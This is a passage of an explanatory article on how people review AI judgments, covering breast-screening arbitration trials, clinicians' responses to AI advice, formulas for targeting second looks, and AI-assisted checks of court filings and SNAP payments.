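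The way the AI presented its findings probably made things worse. The panels didn't see the score it calculated for each box, so a strong suspicion looked the same as a weak one. Women on whom the panels overruled the AI had an average of 1.27 boxes around harmless areas, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A panel that has just rejected one or two boxes may give the next one less attention. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said that they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits that are often harmless), and twelve said it was unreliable when an earlier mammogram existed.

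Some of the reversals also reflect ordinary disagreement among experts. In the human arm, where no AI was involved, the new panels declined to recall 26 of the 352 women whose cancers the original screening had found.

### Whether panels hold AI to a stricter standard

A panel might also discount a flag just because it came from an AI system. Warren and colleagues couldn't test this, because the boxes on the images showed the panel which cases the AI had read. A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD gives some indication. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and consensus panels discussed every woman whom at least one of the three had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the panels recalled 14.2% of the women whom a single radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom the AI alone had flagged. Among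 the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a single radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI alone.

Multiplying the two rates gives about 5 cancers for every 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist and about 10 for every 1,000 flagged by the AI. The panels found twice as many cancers per AI flag even though they recalled those women at a third of the rate. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a smaller contrast among recalled women when only invasive cancers are counted, with 13% having cancer after an AI flag and 3.07% after a single radiologist's flag.

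These figures suggest that the panels demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag, but they don't prove that the panels were too strict. If the panels were good at picking out the few AI flags that mattered, very few of the women they sent home would have had cancer. Checking this requires knowing how many of those women later developed interval cancers, which AuntMinnie notes the investigators planned to analyse once enough time had passed.

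A smaller experiment directly varied whether readers knew if they were checking a person or an AI system. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second reader saw boxes that either an AI system or one of five other radiologists had drawn, and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. There was no panel, so the second reader's decision was final. All the boxes looked alike, but for a random half of the cases the researchers told the second reader whether a person or the AI had drawn them.

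The second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had gone first, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. The researchers disclosed human first readers as well as AI ones, and the two percentages seem to cover both kinds of case, although the abstract attributes the difference to learning that the first reader was an AI. People may simply review more carefully when they know whose work it is.

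Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%). The AI alone was correct on 74.0% of breasts and the human first readers on 84.5%, mostly because the AI raised more false alarms. The second readers closed more than half of that gap. In a statistical model that held the correctness of the first reading constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one.

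The extra scrutiny also led second readers to dismiss correctly marked cancers. This happened 13 times, always when the mark came from the AI rather than a human first reader. The second readers knew the mark was the AI's in only seven of those cases, so open distrust of AI can't explain the other six. The AI's boxes may have been less convincing because of their size or the number of false boxes nearby. With so few cases this is only a suggestion, but it fits what happened in the London panels.

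People probably behaved differently in the experiment than in ordinary screening, because more than a third of the women had cancer, against fewer than one in 100 in a normal session, and the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. The relative differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages.

### A simulation that reused old decisions

Before Warren and colleagues ran their panels, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) had estimated the effect of arbitration from historical records of 275,900 screenings in the UK and Hungary, using an AI system from the company Kheiron. The simulation paired the AI with the original first reader, kept their shared answer when they agreed, and used the original arbitrator's decision when they disagreed.

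Many of these disputes had no arbitration decision because the two human readers had agreed. In those cases, the simulation used the second reader's opinion. In effect, it assumed that the AI would be overruled whenever both human readers disagreed with it. It also assumed that arbitrators who had seen a second human opinion would have decided the same way if they had seen the AI's instead.

Under these rules, the simulated process recalled only 27 of the 111 interval cancers and 37 of the 177 next-round cancers that the AI had flagged early. The first reader alone had flagged 26 interval cancers and 41 next-round cancers, so the AI added almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues expected that real arbitrators who could see the AI's findings might do better, and described their detection results as a probable lower bound.

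The London panels in Warren and colleagues' study recalled women for about 24% of the AI's correct flags on interval and next-round cancers, hardly more than the 22% in the simulation. The AI systems and screening centres were different, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but the simulation's harshest assumption was not badly wrong. Showing arbitrators the AI's boxes was not enough to make them act on most of the cancers that two human readers had passed over.

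### AI as a third reader

A programme can also keep both human readers and add the AI. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tried this in a working German programme between August 2023 and February 2024, in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. For each of 15,356 women, two radiologists from a group of ten read the mammograms without seeing the AI's assessment. If either reader found the mammograms suspicious, or if Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave its highest risk score, the case went to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a programme director could see the AI's findings.

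| | Two readers | Two readers and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for the consensus conference | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The AI therefore sent 861 additional women to the conference, which recalled 149 of them and found ten cancers. Each additional cancer took about 86 discussions and 15 recalls, compared with 13 discussions and between six and seven recalls per cancer found by the two human readers alone.

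These ten cancers show that panels sometimes act on a flag raised only by the AI. It is less clear how much the women benefited. Nine of the cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a hormone-sensitive, slow-growing type. Lehnen and colleagues raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating a cancer that would never have caused harm. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the human readers found, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type.

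Lehnen and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one reader. The programme would have found about 110 cancers instead of the 105 that two people found, but this difference could be due to chance. The conference would have had 1,848 cases. They averaged the results of all ten readers to get these figures, so no actual pair of readers produced them.

The German study can't show which cancers its conference wrongly dismissed, because it followed women only until the end of that screening round. A cancer that the AI flagged and the conference rejected would not appear in the results, so the sensitivity of the three readers together is 100% by definition. Without their 39 months of follow-up, Warren and colleagues would also have missed 80 of the 93 reversals, which involved cancers that doctors diagnosed only later.

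### Less reading and more arbitration

The main practical argument for replacing the second human reader with AI is the shortage of staff. Warren and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in the UK. With the AI as second reader, human screen reads fell by half, from 91,204 to 45,602, but the number of arbitrations rose. The reduction in reads was 46% after counting the women whose images the AI couldn't process, who would still need two human readers.

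| | Arbitrations, human arm | Arbitrations, AI arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 (disagreements only) | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Centre 2 (every flagged woman) | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |
| Both centres | 3,449 | 5,283 | +53% |

The increase was much larger at the first centre because of its arbitration rule. Two human readers there rarely disagreed, but the AI disagreed with the first reader far more often. The second centre was already sending every woman whom anyone flagged to arbitration, so the AI added only the women whom it alone flagged. The additional arbitrations at the first centre lowered its recall rate from 4.3% to 3.7% with no loss of sensitivity, while the second centre's recall rate hardly changed.

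Sharma and colleagues' simulation had predicted a larger increase, from 3.3% of screenings to 12.3%. The second readers in their records could see the first reader's opinion before giving their own, which may have kept the number of disagreements between people artificially low. An AI system that reads every mammogram independently would then produce many more disagreements, even if it were at least as accurate as the person it replaced.

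Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. Their own counts seem to support a smaller saving. Under the same assumption, the total is 108,449 read-equivalents in the human arm and 72,017 in the AI arm, a saving of 34%. Kelly and colleagues used the same multiplier for five services and estimated a saving of 32%. Sharma and colleagues estimated a saving of between 30.0% and 44.8%, depending on how long an arbitration takes.

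It is much more certain that AI saves time than how much it saves. The AI arm in London needed 45,602 fewer reads and 1,834 more arbitrations, so the saving would disappear only if an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a read. But the time saved and the time added may belong to different staff. In some UK services, specially trained radiographers do screen reads but not arbitrations. Such a service could save radiographers' time and still lack enough senior readers for its arbitration panels.

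The number of arbitrations also depends on how often the AI flags mammograms, which can change after installation. Kelly and colleagues ran the system on 9,266 new mammograms at two London services without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds on images from about eight years earlier. In the first weeks it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The researchers then raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer X-ray machines partly explained the high initial rates. In the historical data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. A service that relied on estimates from old images could therefore have far more cases to arbitrate than it had planned for.

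## Directing extra review to the cases people get wrong

In the breast-screening studies, every disagreement went to arbitration, although most of the disputed mammograms showed no cancer. A clinic that can't spare the staff for this could use *targeted review*, which gives extra scrutiny only to cases where the person is likely to be wrong and another look is likely to help.

A clinic can choose the cases from its own records in five steps:

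1. Sort past cases into kinds, such as moles on different parts of the body. For each kind, use the cases with a known diagnosis to count how often the dermatologist, the AI system and both of them were wrong.
2. Estimate how often she adopts correct advice and wrong advice on that kind of mole.
3. Calculate how many right decisions a second look would add.
4. Subtract the cost of the extra look, expressed in right decisions.
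5. Review the kinds with the highest remaining value first, and stop when the staff run out of time or the value falls to zero.

Steps 1 and 2 require a record of what she thought before she saw the AI's answer. Step 3 uses the second-look formula, divided by the number of disputes:

gain per dispute = (only AI right × uptake of correct advice − only person right × uptake of wrong advice) ÷ (only AI right + only person right).

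### Weak areas and areas where review helps

The table applies the formula to invented figures for three kinds of mole. Her errors and the AI's are independent for moles on the face and back but overlap heavily for moles under the nails. She adopts 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, the average rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. All counts are per 1,000 moles.

| Where the mole is | Dermatologist wrong | AI wrong | Both wrong | Disputes | Right decisions gained | Gain per dispute |
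|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 300 | 100 | 30 | 340 | 78 | 0.23 |
| Back | 100 | 100 | 10 | 180 | 13 | 0.07 |
| Nails | 300 | 250 | 220 | 110 | 21 | 0.19 |

The dermatologist is equally weak on faces and nails, but second looks add nearly four times as many correct decisions on faces. Under the nails, the AI makes 220 of the same 300 mistakes she does, so almost three-quarters of her mistakes there never produce a disagreement. Reviewing the remaining disagreements is still worthwhile, but it leaves most of her mistakes uncorrected.

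To correct the rest, someone would have to examine nail moles on which she and the AI agree. About a quarter of those agreed answers are wrong (220 of 890). A colleague who corrected 40% of the shared mistakes and changed 5% of the right answers to wrong ones would add about 6 right decisions per 100 moles reviewed, almost as many as second looks at disputed moles on the back. On faces, where only 30 of 660 agreed answers are wrong, the same colleague would introduce more mistakes than they corrected.

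Suppose the clinic is willing to take a second look at up to ten disputes to gain one right decision. A second look is then worthwhile if it adds at least 0.1 right decisions on average, which is true for disputes about faces and nails but not backs. If the clinic has 1,000 moles of each kind and time for 400 second looks, it should review all 340 face disputes and 60 of the nail disputes, for a gain of about 89 right decisions. Reviewing 400 disputes chosen at random would gain about 71.

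The ranking also depends on how she responds to advice. If she adopted only 10% of the correct advice about faces, perhaps because she is overconfident there, the gain per dispute would fall to 0.04. Disputes about faces, one of her weakest areas, would then be the least useful to send back to her, and it might be better to send them to a colleague.

The AI's confidence can't replace these estimates, because a model can be confidently wrong, as Shi and colleagues found on unsafe robot tasks.

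### Fitting the AI's mistakes to its user

A developer can also change which mistakes the AI makes by moving the threshold at which it flags a case, training it on more examples of one kind, or penalising one kind of mistake more heavily. To fit the threshold to one dermatologist, the developer would apply the second-look formula separately to malignant and harmless moles at each possible threshold, then choose the threshold with the best total.

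*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an older experiment on how much the type of mistake matters. The researchers recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or stalled. After practice, the players judged 40 videos alone and later another 40 with a recommendation visible from the start.

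All three versions of the simulated AI were right 75% of the time. They differed only in whether they were better at recognising stalled or flowing vessels. The players themselves recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones.

The version made no clear difference to the weakest or the strongest players. The 16 weakest improved from 51% to 67%, still below the AI, and the nine strongest stayed at 88%. The differences appeared among the 33 players in the middle.

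| Version of the AI | Stalled vessels it recognised | Flowing vessels it recognised | Middle players alone | Middle players with AI | Finished above the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 70% | 2 of 12 |
| Better at flowing | 55% | 95% | 68% | 72% | 5 of 13 |
| Better at stalled | 95% | 55% | 70% | 80% | 6 of 8 |

Middle players gained most from the AI that was strong where they were weak. But that group had only eight people and was slightly ahead to begin with. The reported test also compares the groups' accuracy across both rounds, not how much each group improved. Across all 58 players, the three versions of the AI did not differ significantly.

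If players had adopted 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice from every version of the AI, their expected gains would have been almost equal, at 5.1 to 5.6 points. Any larger difference must come from how people respond to the advice. Judging by the published agreement rates, players adopted about 42% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice from the AI that was better at stalled vessels, compared with about 37% and 17% from the AI that was better at flowing vessels. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages. When an AI wrongly calls a flowing vessel stalled, a player who is good at recognising flow can see the mistake.

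Most players did not know which mistakes their AI tended to make, and in every group the most common answer was that it was wrong equally often on both kinds of vessel. Players could therefore benefit from a well-fitted AI without understanding its weaknesses. Ten said they used the AI to check their answer or looked again when it disagreed. Five mainly acted on its "stalled" recommendations, and some of them went back to the video in response to find what they had missed.

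The best version also depends on how common each kind of case is. Half of the vessels in the experiment were stalled, but in the ordinary game flowing vessels are four times as common as stalled ones. At that ratio, the AI that was better at stalled vessels would be right 63% of the time, and almost two-thirds of its "stalled" flags would be wrong. If the players' recognition rates stayed the same, those using this AI would be right about 79% of the time, no more than those using the AI that was better at flowing vessels. They would still find more stalls, which might matter more than overall accuracy.

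An AI that often errs on tasks its user is good at could lose that user's trust in everything else, but Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) found a more complicated pattern in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 611 online participants to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants had a useful rule for one crop but had to work out the water needs of the other, harder crop themselves. They could leave either prediction to an AI.

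When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, participants used it less for the easy one, even though its predictions there were as good as possible. When it made systematic errors on the easy crop, they used it more for the hard one. Users may therefore trust an AI more with tasks they do badly if it errs only on tasks they do well. However, the participants handed over whole tasks and could see that the two crops were separate. A dermatologist can't always tell in advance whether a mole is the kind her AI misjudges.

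### Withholding advice

An AI can also target its advice by showing it only where it is likely to help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed an adviser fitted to one expert, who judges each case first. Advice that contradicts her takes time to resolve, so the adviser withholds it unless the expected benefit exceeds that cost. For a yes-or-no question on which all errors are equally bad, their rule reduces to showing contradictory advice when

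chance she accepts it × (2 × chance it is right − 1) > cost of the contradiction.

The term in brackets is the chance that changing her answer would help, minus the chance that it would hurt. If she accepts 34% of such advice and it is right 80% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.34 × 0.6, or about 0.20 right decisions. If it is right only 60% of the time, the benefit is about 0.07. If showing advice counts as a loss of 0.1 right decisions, the adviser would show the first piece of advice and withhold the second.

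To estimate how likely she is to accept advice, the clinic first has her judge practice cases with an ordinary AI adviser. It records her answers, her confidence and which advice she accepts. The estimate depends on her confidence and the AI's, but not on whether the advice is right. The rule therefore doesn't account for her ability to notice when the AI is confident but wrong. An expert who is good at this would gain more from advice that contradicts her than the rule predicts, so the adviser would withhold too much of it.

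The method also trains the adviser to maximise the team's expected result. The adviser can give up some accuracy on cases the expert already handles well to give better advice on the cases she gets wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in simulations that combined real datasets with modelled human behaviour. Their adviser added more value than alternatives that ignored some of these factors, and it generally did not leave the expert worse off.

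The simulations assume that the expert keeps her own answer when she receives no advice. That is reasonable if she has already answered, but withholding advice can influence someone who has not. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Each read descriptions of nine real patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these.

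The clinicians had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two groups. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and instead showed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only decisions for which the AI's prediction was one of those withheld from the second group.

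| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated for a condition they did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients not treated for a condition they had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level without AI. But clinicians still missed 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They missed conditions just as often when they were shown wrong predictions.

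This happened even though the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, usually from its own uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the right ones.

Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. They may also have focused on the conditions that had visible predictions. Missed conditions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians who had used one were also more likely to be physicians, older and male.

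The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the differences from that baseline. Comparing the two AI groups with each other avoids this problem, but Jabbour and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between their 50% and 55%. A clinic that wants to withhold uncertain advice would do better to collect the clinician's judgement first, so that a missing prediction can't affect it.

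### Whom to ask and what to ask about

If a clinic wants someone other than the dermatologist to review a case, it has to choose that person. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose asking the expert most likely to disagree with the AI. They used 98 images of the cervix that six physicians had each rated for quality. The physicians disagreed on about two-thirds of the images.

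They compared two ways of finding a dissenter. One trains a separate model of each physician and picks the physician whose predicted answer is furthest from the AI's. The other trains a single model on everyone's ratings, calculates how its prediction would change if each physician's past ratings counted slightly more, and picks the physician whose ratings would move the prediction furthest from the AI's answer. On the images that divided the physicians, the chosen physician disagreed with the AI 64% of the time with the separate models and 72% of the time with the single model.

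The single model needs fewer ratings from each physician, and it spread the requests more evenly. But the score measures only disagreement, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether the second opinions improved decisions. A colleague who calls nearly every mole harmless would almost always disagree when the AI says "malignant", but his opinion would provide almost no information about the mole. To improve decisions, the clinic needs a colleague who tends to be right when the dermatologist and the AI are wrong.

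A reviewer can also focus on particular parts of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) study which parts of a long document a person should check after an AI has assessed all of them. They tested their method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AI models scored each paper on ten aspects, including originality, clarity and whether the evidence supported the claims. The researchers aimed to predict human reviewers' average score while asking people about only a few of these aspects.

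In their simplest version, the value of asking about one aspect is

value = (predictive relevance)² × residual variance.

Residual variance is the variation in human judgements that the AI's scores can't predict. Predictive relevance is how much the overall score changes with that unpredicted part. An aspect is therefore worth checking only if it has both.

The average size of the disagreement between people and an AI is a poor guide to where extra review would help. Suppose reviewers give three papers 3, 5 and 7 for clarity, and the AI gives them 5, 7 and 9. The AI is two points too high every time, so anyone who knows this can subtract two without asking a person. Suppose the reviewers give the same papers 4, 6 and 8 for evidence, and the AI gives each of them 6. The average disagreement is smaller, but the AI's scores contain no information about which paper is best. If both aspects matter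 equally, the reviewer should check the evidence scores.

The results were consistent with this. One prediction model using GPT-5-mini's scores had an average error of about 0.70 points with those scores alone, 0.475 with human judgements on the three best aspects, and 0.481 with human judgements on all ten. Choosing two aspects by predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than choosing them by the formula.

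Predicted disagreement can also mislead a clinic choosing whole cases for a second look. The dermatologist and the AI disagree on 180 of every 1,000 moles on the back and only 110 of every 1,000 under the nails, but second looks add 13 correct decisions for moles on the back and 21 for those under the nails.

The method chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. ICLR could therefore get the same result by always asking reviewers about those three, without running a formula on each paper. The data also favoured the method somewhat, because an AI extracted the human judgements from the same reviews that supplied the overall scores. When Tan and colleagues took the judgements from one reviewer and the scores from the others, two aspects still captured 86% to 94% of the available improvement over the AI alone. The target was always the reviewers' opinions,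 so these results don't show whether the reviewers were right.

The method never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it. A rare but serious problem adds little variance, so a formula of this kind will tend not to select it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check such aspects, even when the formula doesn't select them. For a skin clinic, this could mean always reviewing moles that might be a rare but fast-growing cancer.

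### Directing reviewers to possible mistakes

A flag may save more time if it shows the reviewer where to look. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued, usually because the other side never responded. Before granting one, the court must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements, but its staff have only about four minutes per case.

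The researchers built an assistant that judges whether each requirement is met and quotes the relevant passages or tables. They trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students had up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant saw its answer before giving their own.

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points per requirement and reduced review time by 26%. The table shows the 204 case reviews in each group.

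| Requirement | Defective cases | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and legal time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
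| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Only the accuracy gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. To check those requirements, students had to search many pages for a particular fact, and the assistant showed them where to find it. It saved little time on the requirement to prove that the debtor had agreed to the debt, because students already knew where to look. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than students alone or the AI alone, though Worledge and colleagues note that the margin over the AI alone is not statistically significant.

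Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Across the first three requirements, the published rates imply that unaided students found 53 of 65 defects but rejected about 93 valid items. With the assistant, they found 55 defects and rejected about 41 valid items. On most of the requirements, someone who marked every case as satisfied would have been at least as accurate as the unaided students.

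The Los Angeles court has the opposite problem. Worledge and colleagues found that it had granted all 92 default-judgment requests they examined, including six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The experiment provides less evidence about catching such defects. Students with the assistant found 9 of 11, and those without it found 8. The difference was larger when a creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant found 17 of 18 such cases, and those without it found 11.

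Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The assistant helped because its correct answers prevented more errors than its wrong answers caused. But it covered every requirement in every case, so the experiment did not test whether reviewing only some of them would have worked as well.

A state agency with thousands of applications has to make that choice. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated it for SNAP, the US programme that helps poorer households buy food. Under a 2025 law, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. A state can reduce its error rate by having experienced staff check some cases before it pays, and the simulation compared three ways of choosing them:

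- Statistical risk scores rank the cases, and staff search selected parts of each file.
- An AI compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags possible errors for staff to check.
- Staff check the AI's flags in order of risk, then search the cases without flags in the same order.

Of the 27 states and districts that began at or above 6%, risk scores brought 25 below that level, AI flags brought 19, and the combination brought 26. Where both risk scores and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. The flags alone were not enough in some places because they can catch errors such as a wage that a caseworker copied incorrectly from a payslip, but miss others, such as a job that the applicant never mentioned.

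In the combined method, staff check the flag on a flagged case but skip the ordinary search, so they can miss other errors in the same file, such as undeclared income. This is one reason the method fell just short in Washington, DC, where it removed 55% of payment errors by value but needed to remove about 57%.

Most of the cost advantage follows from the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that a flag takes five minutes to check, that 80% of flags are real errors, and that staff correct 80% of those. An hour spent on flags therefore corrects about 7.7 errors. An ordinary search of one part of a file is assumed to take ten minutes and to find an error half the time if there is one. Even if every part contained one error, an hour of searching would correct only three. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and the combination remained cheaper than risk scores in most places. But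 the simulation didn't involve an AI reading SNAP files or staff reviewing flags. It shows what an accurate flagging system would be worth, but whether an agency could build one is still unknown.

### Keeping the estimates reliable

None of these experiments tested the full procedure, in which a clinic estimates the value of review for each kind of case and sends people only the cases where review is most valuable. The main difficulty is that each person makes few recorded mistakes. If a dermatologist was wrong on 6 of 20 nail moles with a known diagnosis, her true error rate could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. Her uptake rates are even harder to estimate, because 100 moles on the back would produce only about nine disputes in which the AI was right and nine in which it was wrong.

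Chance can also make a person look weak in an area where they are not. Suppose a dermatologist is wrong on 20% of moles on every part of the body, and the clinic has 20 labelled moles from each of ten parts. On the part where she seems weakest, she will typically have made about seven mistakes, or 35%. If the clinic then starts reviewing her decisions on moles from that part, her results there will probably improve even if the review does nothing. The clinic can reduce this problem by pooling the records of similar dermatologists, as Inkpen and colleagues suggest for users of similar skill. Pooling gives steadier estimates but hides weaknesses particular to one person.

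Weak areas also change, partly because review gives people practice. If the dermatologist's error rate on faces fell from 30% to 15%, the gain per dispute would drop from 0.23 to 0.13. A clinic using old records would keep sending her cases she no longer needs to see again. An update to the AI can change the ranking just as much. To notice these changes, the clinic has to keep collecting her initial judgements and confirmed diagnoses, including for moles it does not select for review.

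Too many requests for review could make her take each one less seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. In the example with 1,000 moles of each kind, having her review disputes about backs as well as faces gains 13 correct decisions. But if the 180 extra requests made her adopt 29% instead of 34% of the correct advice about faces, she would make about 14 fewer correct decisions about faces, so the clinic's decisions would be slightly worse overall despite her extra work.

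She might also pay less attention to moles that the clinic has not marked for review. Targeting 400 disputes gained about 89 right decisions, but a drop of three and a half percentage points in her accuracy on the other 2,600 moles would cancel that gain. There is some reason to take this risk seriously, because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more conditions when the AI withheld its predictions.

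Tan and colleagues recommend fully reviewing a random sample of cases, which would also provide new data for the estimates. If the clinic mixed these cases with the targeted ones, the dermatologist would have less reason to assume that every case sent back to her contains a mistake, or that every other case is safe.
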